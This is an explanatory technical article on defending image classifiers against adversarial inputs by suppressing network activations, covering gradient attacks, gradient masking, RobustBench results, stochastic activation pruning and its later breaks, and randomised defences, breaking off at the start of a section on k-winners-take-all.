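# Defending neural networks against adversarial inputs by suppressing parts of the network

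## Adversarial inputs and the idea of switching parts of a network off

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. The best-known examples are photographs in which a person cannot see the alteration. The network classifies the original correctly but assigns the altered version to another class, often with high confidence. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade and have not solved it even for very small images.

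Most defences change how the network learns or clean the input before it reaches the network. A smaller group acts inside the network. Each unit in a layer of a neural network computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Suppression means reducing some activations or setting them to zero while the network processes an input, or permanently removing units. Researchers hope that an attack works mainly through certain parts of the network and that the network can do its job without them.

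### What the attacker knows and may change

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace it entirely, so every test of a defence states a limit. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes this limit in its formal definition of an adversarial alteration, which must change the network's answer but not a human annotator's. Experimenters can't ask a human about every altered image, so they instead set a perturbation bound, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, usually to any one pixel value. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck, with a bound of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

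The set-up also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure, its weights (the numbers set by training) and the details of the defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, make one exception. If the defence draws random numbers while it runs, the attacker knows how it draws them but not which ones will come up. A transfer attack requires less knowledge of the target. The attacker computes the altered image on a different network, to which they have full access, and then uses it on the target. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

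### Gradient attacks

The usual attacks run the machinery of training in reverse. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is larger the worse the output fits the correct label. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

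x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel value, which measures how fast the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so crude a step works by considering a unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the worst direction, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With ε at 8/255 and an assumed average weight of 0.1, the sum moves by about 9.6, though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. The sum moves this far because all the small changes push it the same way. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so training on it gives little protection.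 One of their networks for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, and a network of the same kind trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, starting from a random point within the bound. Each time, it computes the gradient, changes each pixel value by a small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and moves any value outside the bound back to the edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

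They also used PGD as a defence. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial inputs that one generates afresh during training. In their formulation it is a problem of two nested parts: an inner search for the perturbation δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) largest, and an outer search for the weights that make this worst-case loss smallest. For CIFAR-10 they generated the training images with seven PGD steps. The resulting network gave these accuracies with a bound of 8/255:

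| Attack | Network on which the attack was computed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, 1 step | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second network with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The same network with ordinary training only | 86.0% |

The defended network's accuracy is 86% under transfer attacks from an ordinary network, but it falls to about 46% when the attacker has access to the defended network and takes 20 steps. A paper that had tested the defence only with those transfer attacks could have reported the higher figure.

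### What a robust accuracy figure measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated bound. The ideal measure would be the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the bound, but computing this is intractable for networks of any useful size. An attack gives only an upper limit on it, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*. If the attack fails on an image, either no adversarial version exists or the attack did not find it.

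Attacks often miss adversarial inputs that exist. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the usual loss function, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a network is extremely confident. On one published network almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD had little to follow. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the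 network. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy fell below the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than ten points for 13 networks.

The underlying problem is called gradient masking, in which a defence hides or distorts the gradients that an attack follows without removing the adversarial inputs. Suppression is especially prone to it. A unit at zero passes no gradient back to the image, and a rule that switches units on and off abruptly makes the output jump, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output a short distance away. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, all from one 2018 conference and all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and broke six of those completely and one partly. One of their tools, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA),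 is particularly relevant to suppression defences. It runs the defended network forward unchanged and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute only when computing the gradient.

They also listed the usual signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks of many steps, which suggests that the longer attack has got stuck.
- Attacks without access to the gradients succeed more often than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
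- An attack with no bound at all fails to bring accuracy down to zero. It always should, because an attacker without a bound can turn any image into any other.
- Random search within the bound finds adversarial inputs where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger bound does not make the attack more successful.

A defence can pass all five checks and still be broken. The stricter test is an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only existing techniques. Nearly all of the defences had already withstood adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them. Those researchers had mostly reused an attack that had worked against an earlier defence, without working out what would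 defeat their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so a good AutoAttack score is necessary but does not prove that a defence is robust.

### The current best on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the accuracy of defended networks under AutoAttack, but ranks them by their lowest robust accuracy under any known attack, including AutoAttack. Its leading CIFAR-10 network in 2026, with the bound of 8/255, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An undefended network scores 94.78% and 0%. The network of Mądry and colleagues, the best of its day, now has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

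*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the leading network, which still ranked first in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). Bartoldson and colleagues trained it adversarially with 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They extrapolated from a series of smaller networks that this approach levels off near 90%. They estimate that people would also score about 90% on the same altered images, because the alteration has changed what the picture shows in roughly a tenth of them. The 8/255 bound is therefore an imperfect stand-in for "a human sees no difference", and 90% is a more sensible ceiling than 100%.

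Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) have since reported a higher figure, 76.63%, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, for a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. The network starts from random internal states, so they tested it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, and they say the result cannot be compared directly with the leaderboard.

RobustBench's general rules exclude randomised networks, networks whose gradients are zero and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues explained that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test can handle them. Many suppression defences come close to one of these descriptions. One example is the network in second place, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) built in *MeanSparse* by taking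 the leading network, leaving its weights unchanged and adding a suppression step before each activation function. The step treats each channel separately, a channel being the outputs of one filter at all positions of the image. Wherever an output lies within a set distance of the channel's average over the training set, the step replaces it with that average. Other outputs pass through unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but can be exploited by an attacker.

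Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to a record 75.28%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. But the gradient is zero within the blocked range, and when testers used BPDA to get around that, the gain disappeared. The same happened with two other networks, one of them on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar image set with a hundred classes.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, best known attack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
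|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the network is slightly less robust with the extra step than without it, though two of the differences are well under a point and could fairly be called ties. The defence had looked like the best in the world under the standard test, but it added no robustness under a better one.

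Adversarially trained networks are also usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and papers seldom report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average. Of the 186 robust networks compared across four test settings, only two had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, each by less than half a point.

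### A small model of why suppression can help, and what it costs

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) devised a classification task simple enough to show by calculation why robustness can reduce accuracy. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is almost pure noise, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number.

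Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. However, the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it will favour the weak features over the strong one.

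An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2η, can shift each weak feature by that amount away from the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. As in FGSM, many small changes have a large effect because they all push in the same direction. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

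Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most p/(1 − p) × δ against this attacker, however it combines the features. Here p is the reliability of the strong feature. If p is 95% and clean accuracy is 99%, robust accuracy is at most 0.95/0.05 × 1% = 19%.

The 19% comes from comparing two groups of inputs. The first is the 5% of unaltered inputs with label −1 whose strong feature is wrongly +1, while their weak features lean towards −1. The second is the 95% of inputs with label +1 whose strong feature is correctly +1, but whose weak features lean towards −1 after the attack. The two groups look exactly alike, so no classifier can tell them apart. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on at most 1% of unaltered inputs, so even if all its errors fall in the first group, it outputs +1 for at most a fifth of that group.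 It therefore also outputs +1, which is now the correct label, for at most a fifth of the second group, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. The same holds with the labels exchanged.

The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls, from 76% at 96% clean accuracy to 95% at 95%. A classifier that suppresses all the weak features and uses only the strong one reaches that last point, scoring 95% on both clean and attacked inputs for any perturbation bound below 1. Compared with the classifier that averages the weak features, it loses almost five points of clean accuracy and gains about 95 points of robust accuracy. Suppression helps here because attacks can succeed only through the weak features, but it lowers clean accuracy because those features were informative.

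Adversarial training leads to the same solution on its own. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a standard kind of linear classifier and slightly more informative weak features, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. They then tested linear classifiers on the handwritten digits of the MNIST set. Adversarial training gave no weight to features whose correlation with the label was below a certain level. More relevant to suppression, they also obtained a robust classifier through ordinary training, simply by leaving out the poorly correlated features. As they put more of these features back, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

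The model assumes that the attacker cannot change one feature, that this feature is good enough to use alone, and that the weak features are independent of one another and separate from the strong one. On the model's invented data, no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Whether this is true for real photographs is an open question, and Tsipras and colleagues allow that it may not be. The most important assumption is that the weak features are known. In a real network, the same activations mix strong and weak evidence, and a defender has to guess which ones to suppress.

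### How suppression defences vary

Suppression defences differ largely in how they guess which parts to switch off. Some choose at random. This achieves little in the toy model, because a classifier that averages a random half of the 10,000 weak features is right about 98.3% of the time on clean inputs and 1.7% under attack. Randomness may still hinder an attacker who cannot predict which units will be active, but an attacker can respond by averaging gradients over many random draws. Other defences keep only the largest activations, on the theory that these carry the real signal. Size would be a bad guide in the toy model, where noise alone makes about 3,200 of the weak features larger than the strong one. It may be a better guide in a trained network, which rescales its features, but this is not guaranteed.

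A third approach is to learn which parts to suppress. The defender adds a gate, a small component that multiplies each activation or channel by a number, often between zero and one, and trains it so that the network does well on adversarial inputs. The adjustment can also strengthen activations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) strengthens some and weakens others on top of adversarial training, and reports better accuracy under AutoAttack than comparable add-ons achieve, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. With any learned gate, some of the robustness may come from the accompanying adversarial training rather than from the suppression.

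Defences also differ in the size of the part they switch off. The smallest is a single activation. A channel is larger because it covers the whole image. In transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent vision models, the natural choice is often an attention head, one of several units in a layer that work in parallel and pass information between positions in the input. The largest is a whole layer or a block of layers. Larger parts leave fewer choices to get right, but switching one off removes more useful computation along with whatever the attacker was exploiting.

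The timing of the suppression makes the most difference to the attacker. If the defender removes parts permanently, the result is an ordinary, smaller network, which is easy to test honestly because standard white-box attacks apply without modification. If the network decides anew for each input what to suppress, the attacker's changes to the image can also change that decision, so a white-box attacker may be able to steer the suppression towards the parts that were helping. The last option is to suppress parts only when an alarm suggests that an input has been tampered with. This is meant to keep full clean accuracy on ordinary inputs and use the robust, reduced network for the rest. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits what this can achieve. It holds for every classifier, including one that uses an alarm, because in their model an attacked input looks exactly like an unaltered input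 of the other class. An alarm can help only if attacks leave some trace that ordinary inputs lack and that the attacker cannot erase.

Detecting that someone has altered an input doesn't identify the correct answer, so the system still needs a way to respond. One option is rejection, which means declining to answer; *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023), for example, proposes networks that respond "I don't know". Classifying the altered input correctly is harder, and it is the only response that counts towards robust accuracy.

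In the toy model, a classifier can have very low robust accuracy and still give few wrong answers. Suppose it declines to answer whenever the strong feature disagrees with the average of the weak ones. On clean inputs it declines about 5% of the time and is almost never wrong otherwise. Under the attack it declines about 95% of the time and is wrong on nearly all the rest, so its robust accuracy is close to zero, but it gives wrong answers on only about 5% of attacked inputs. That may be perfectly good for a system that can hand doubtful cases to a person, but the attack would stop a robot or a car that has to act on every image.

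## Dropping activations at random: stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), one of the first suppression defences, suppresses activations at random but is more likely to keep large ones. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, designed it to be added to an existing network without further training. Attackers reported in 2018 that they had broken it, but in 2020 it turned out that they had mistakenly attacked a weakened version. Their attack failed on the real one, but a different attack then succeeded.

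### The pruning step

SAP works through the network layer by layer. In each layer it acts after the activation function, here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The steps are:

1. Divide the size of each activation by the total size of all activations in the layer. The results add up to 1 and serve as probabilities.
2. Draw activations at random with these probabilities, a fixed number of times. The same activation can come up more than once.
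3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each surviving activation by the chance it had of surviving, and pass the results to the next layer.

If an activation h has probability p on each draw, the chance that it never comes up in r draws is (1 − p)ʳ. It therefore survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ and, if it does, becomes h / (1 − (1 − p)ʳ). For a layer with the four activations 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the numbers are:

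| Activation | Probability on each draw | Chance of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.9 |

If the four draws are 4, 4, 3 and 1, the next layer receives 4.6, 3.9, 0 and 2.9. The smallest activation almost triples, and the second smallest is set to zero.

The rescaling keeps each activation the same on average. The activation of 1, for example, becomes 2.9 about 34% of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to 1. In a linear network, the average output with SAP would equal the output without it. Real networks are not linear, but Dhillon and colleagues found that with enough draws SAP performed much like the original network.

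So on average SAP hardly suppresses anything. Suppression helped in the previous section's toy model because it removed the weak features permanently. Under SAP, weak evidence still reaches the next layer at its usual average strength, with noise added, so any protection has to come mainly from the noise.

The number of draws controls the amount of noise. Dhillon and colleagues got the best results with as many draws as the layer has activations, a setting they called SAP-100. In a large layer, this leaves at least about 37% of the activations at zero, including those that ReLU had already set to zero. Finally, they ran each image through the network several times with fresh draws and averaged the outputs.

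### The argument from game theory

Dhillon and colleagues justified the randomness by treating attack and defence as a game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The defender chooses a strategy π for altering the network, and the attacker, who knows π, chooses a strategy ρ for altering the image. The defender wants the π that solves

min over π, max over ρ, of the average of L(network altered by π, x + δ, y),

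where δ is a perturbation drawn from ρ. In many such games the best strategy is random. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins if the sides match. A player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who knows this. A player who shows heads half the time, at random, loses only half the rounds, whatever the opponent does.

Game theory gives a reason to try random defences, but little reason to expect SAP in particular to work. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) later gave the argument some support by showing that when classifier and attacker may both use random strategies, their game always has at least an approximate equilibrium. But a random strategy can still be far from optimal. A player who randomly shows heads 90% of the time loses 90% of the rounds to an opponent who knows the odds. Dhillon and colleagues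 did not derive SAP by solving the game. They based its probabilities on the sizes of the activations, without accounting for what an attacker might do. Averaging the outputs over many passes also weakens the argument, because the average is much more predictable than a single pass.

### The original experiments

The main test used CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with 89.8% accuracy on clean images. One-step FGSM reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 66.3% with a perturbation bound of 1 on the 0-to-255 colour scale, and to 56.4% with a bound of 2. To attack SAP, Dhillon and colleagues averaged the gradient over 100 random draws before taking the step. The conference version of *Stochastic Activation Pruning* reports that, compared with no defence, SAP-100 raised accuracy by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 points at bounds of 1, 2 and 4, but lowered it by 5.2 points at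 a bound of 16 and by 6.5 points on clean images.

They also tried an attack of several steps, in which each step changed every pixel value by 1 and used a gradient averaged over ten draws:

| Bound | Undefended network | SAP-100, attack computed on SAP-100 | SAP-100, attack computed on the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
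| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The results in the fourth column cast doubt on the strong ones in the third. An attacker who ignored the defence did far more damage than one who took it into account, which is a typical sign of gradient masking. A second sign is that the one-step attack did more damage than the longer one at a bound of 2, leaving SAP-100 with an accuracy of 72.7% rather than 80.2%.

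Dhillon and colleagues noticed the difference between the two columns and explained that gradients computed through SAP are noisy and require a lot of computation. Averaging a gradient over 1,000 draws took about six hours for 512 images on eight graphics processors. That explains why the attack was weak, but a weak attack is poor evidence that adversarial inputs are rare. The attack also took only four steps, at a bound of 4.

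Dropout is a common training method that switches units off at random, all with the same probability, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Dhillon and colleagues tried it only when classifying, only during training, and at both times, but none of these made the network more robust. Neither did adding random noise to the weights or activations, or removing small weights, whether by a fixed rule or at random. They called it an open question why SAP worked when the other random methods did not. They suspected that training with dropout makes the network give similar answers whichever units are missing.

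SAP also seemed to improve robustness when combined with adversarial training. Dhillon and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on a mixture of 80% ordinary images and 20% adversarial ones. Adding SAP-100 reduced its clean accuracy from 75.0% to 74.1% and made little difference at small perturbation bounds, but it raised accuracy by 7.8 points at a bound of 16 and by 7.9 points at 32. These gains are hard to interpret because they come from the one-step attack and appear only at two and four times the usual bound of 8.

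Without an attack, SAP lowered performance much more on six Atari games, where a game-playing network's scores fell by between 4.5% in Bowling and 65.8% in BattleZone. Under attack, the network nearly always scored higher with SAP than without it. In one case its score was 3,426% higher, mostly because the undefended network scored so little.

### Averaging the gradient

Athalye and colleagues included SAP among the nine defences in their 2018 study. They wrote that its designers had tested it only with one-step attacks, but they overlooked the short multi-step test described above. Their own attack took many more steps and used expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique Athalye had introduced with three other colleagues a year earlier.

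EOT deals with the fact that a random defence gives a different gradient every time. Suppose that raising a certain pixel value increases the loss with an average slope of 0.1, and that the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A gradient from a single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time. If the attacker averages over 100 draws, most of the noise cancels out and the sign is right 84% of the time. With 1,000 draws it is right 99.9% of the time. The attacker never needs to guess which draw the defender will use, because the aim is an image that does well against the average draw. The mathematical basis is that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

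∇ₓ E[L(f_t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f_t(x), y)],

where f_t is the network with random draw t and E is the average over draws.

At each step of the attack, Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients from ten runs of SAP and moved the image in the direction of that sum. SAP divides by survival probabilities that can be very close to zero, which made some gradients explode, so they also had to fix this numerical problem. They reported that accuracy fell to 9% with a bound of 0.015 and to 0% with a bound of 0.031, which is about 8/255. Even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image all ten times out of ten, accuracy at the larger bound was below 10%.

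### The correction and the second attack

Athalye and Carlini (2018) acknowledged in their conference talk that they might have made mistakes, and noted that their code was public. Carlini and the defence's lead designer, Dhillon, later reported a flaw in the re-implementation of SAP in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020). The flaw had made SAP weaker than it really was, and the EOT attack was not effective against the correct version.

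One possible reason is that the equation above assumes the probabilities of the draws do not depend on the image. In SAP they do, because they are computed from the activations. In the worked example, if the activation of 1 rises slightly, its average value after pruning rises by the same amount, so the true slope is 1. But much of that rise comes from the activation being more likely to survive pruning, which a gradient computed with the draw held fixed leaves out. If the calculation includes the rescaling step, this gradient averages only about 0.24, and taking more draws reduces the noise around that value without bringing it closer to 1.

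Dhillon and Carlini then used BPDA, the other main technique from Athalye and colleagues. Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the output and the loss, and the backward pass starts from the loss and computes how each earlier number affected it. BPDA makes its substitution only on the backward pass.

Athalye and colleagues first applied it to defences that clean an image with some function g before classifying it. g may have no usable gradient, but its output is close to its input, since otherwise it would spoil ordinary images. The attacker can therefore compute the backward pass as if g left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it points in roughly the right direction, which is enough over many steps. Keeping the real defence on the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it on both passes,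 the attack on one defence failed completely and the attack on another became many times less effective.

Athalye and colleagues had already noted that BPDA can give a more useful gradient even for defenses that have one, as SAP does. Dhillon and Carlini applied it to SAP by computing the gradient as though no pruning had taken place. Accuracy fell to 0.1% with a perturbation bound of 0.031.

This attack works because SAP's rescaling, which makes the defense usable, leaves each activation unchanged on average. A backward pass without pruning therefore has the correct average slope of 1 at every pruning step, and none of the noise from SAP's own gradients. To make SAP harder to attack this way, a defender would have to make the pruned network behave less like the original, which would probably reduce clean accuracy further. The original experiments contained a hint of this weakness, since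 attacks computed on the undefended network were already the more effective ones.

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) questioned whether attackers need EOT at all. They repeated the 2018 attack on SAP with one draw per step instead of ten, and it still succeeded on every image. Attacks without EOT also succeeded at least 96% of the time against four other defences. An attack with many small steps uses a fresh draw at each step, so the noise partly cancels out. The SAP result is doubtful, however, because Gao and colleagues reused the 2018 code and may have reused its flaw as well.

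Researchers now often test random defences with several attacks. Habibi and colleagues, for example, tested their network of oscillators with PGD, averaging five gradients at each step. Accuracy fell from 79.8% after 10 steps to 76.1% after 100, as expected of a longer attack. They also ran Square Attack and transfer attacks. Given what happened with SAP, it would make sense to add an attack that removes the randomness from the backward pass.

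### Defensive dropout

Later in 2018, Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed a simpler random defence in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a network with dropout in one layer near the output and kept dropout on when classifying. They raised the dropout rate until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen as far as they would accept.

They tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a chosen wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 43% of the time against defensive dropout and 78% of the time against their own implementation of SAP. Clean accuracy was 77% with defensive dropout and 76% with SAP. On MNIST, defensive dropout reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 14% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

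Wang and colleagues attributed their defense's advantage over SAP to the larger variance of its gradients, which makes them harder for an attacker to follow. This is a reason for caution, because EOT reduces that variance by averaging gradients. The attacker in their tests knew the dropout rates and computed gradients on randomly sampled sub-networks, but Wang and colleagues do not report averaging several gradients at each step. Dhillon and colleagues had found no benefit from using dropout in much the same way, though with a different network and attack. The 14% and 43% are therefore better read as results against an attack with noisy gradients than as measures of robustness.

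### Whether randomness can help in principle

SAP's failure does not rule out a better random defence. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that a random mixture can outperform any single deterministic classifier when the attacker incurs a penalty for altering images. Its method is to take a classifier, find the best attack on it, build a second classifier that does best against that attack, and choose between the two at random. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that later studies found such mixtures more vulnerable than their designers had first reported.

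Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly when mixing helps. Suppose that an attacker can fool network A with one perturbation and network B with another, but cannot fool both with the same one. If the defender picks A or B by tossing a coin, the attacker succeeds only half the time, whereas either network alone would fail every time. If a single perturbation fools both, the coin toss achieves nothing. They call the difference the matching penny gap: the share of networks in the mixture that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest share that one perturbation can fool together. They prove that

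risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap,

where risk is the share of inputs that the attacker can get misclassified. In one small example, no linear classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two of them has a risk of 1/4. In an extreme example, the attacker can fool every classifier in an infinite family, but each requires a perturbation in a different direction. Each classifier alone has a risk of 100%, and a random choice among them has a risk of zero.

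SAP is unlikely to provide such a gain. All its pruned networks share the weights of one original network, and gradients from that network were enough to defeat the defence. This suggests that the pruned networks have largely the same weaknesses. Networks trained separately may differ more. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found that their weak spots were in different places, and used this to argue for switching at random between whole blocks of a network.

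Even where mixing helps, randomness may not be necessary. For problems with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given random one. It calculates how often the random classifier would answer "class 1" and gives that answer whenever the frequency is above a suitable threshold. This isn't guaranteed with more classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs datasets on which the best random classifier has a much lower risk than the best deterministic one, and identifies three conditions the data must meet for this to happen. No one has yet shown such a gain on real image datasets.

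Gao and colleagues describe another difficulty. A random defence disturbs the network's answers, and the defender then tries to recover the lost accuracy by training the network to ignore the disturbance or by taking a vote over many runs. The more successful this is, the more the defended network behaves like the undefended one. They show it with a toy classifier of a single number, to which the defence adds random noise:

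| Version | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted, vote over many runs | 84.1% | 59.4% |

Multiplying the two columns gives 50% in every row, so the noise did not improve robust accuracy, which is measured here over all inputs. The classifier seems more robust only because the noise removed some of the correct answers that the attacker would have overturned anyway. SAP is more complicated than this toy example, but averaging its outputs has a similar effect to the vote.

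Randomness can also make a system easier to attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. Resubmitting an image doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, which gives the same answer every time, but a random classifier that is right about an image 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of being right 20 times in a row.

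They also made three random defences deterministic by using the same random numbers for every image. Two of them add noise to the image, and these kept essentially all their robustness. The third adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67% with a single noise pattern, but rose to 83% when the defence alternated between two patterns and returned to the original level with three. Two or three patterns add very little unpredictability, and an attacker could average over them exactly, so the higher figures may be partly due to a weak attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) supports this suspicion. In tests of defences of this type, perturbations computed under different random draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, so an attack prepared with one draw is in effect a transfer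 attack on another.

A defender can often keep the benefits of noise without the unpredictability. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that, for classifiers that add random noise to the input, fixing a moderate number of noise samples gives a deterministic classifier with closely related performance. Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded from their attacks that adding randomness to a defence without a principled reason rarely helps.

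Randomness is easier to justify as a defence when the attacker can only submit images and read the output scores. Such an attacker must also average out the noise, and every extra draw requires another query. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested several random defences on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack, averaging up to ten queries at each of 1,000 steps. The attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier defence and about 70% against two others. The paper's own method, which multiplies the output scores by a random number, did better, reducing the attacker's success by at least about 45%.

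## Keeping only the strongest activations: k-winners-take-all

Unlike SAP, which an attacker could defeat by ignoring its randomness, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) is deterministic. It keeps the strongest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed it as a replacement for ReLU. They suspected that an accurate network will always have adversarial inputs, so they designed k-WTA to make these inputs hard to find instead of removing them, which is a deliberate form of gradient masking.

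### The activation function

k-WTA keeps the k largest outputs of a layer. Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues set k as a fixed share of each layer:

k = γN, rounded down,

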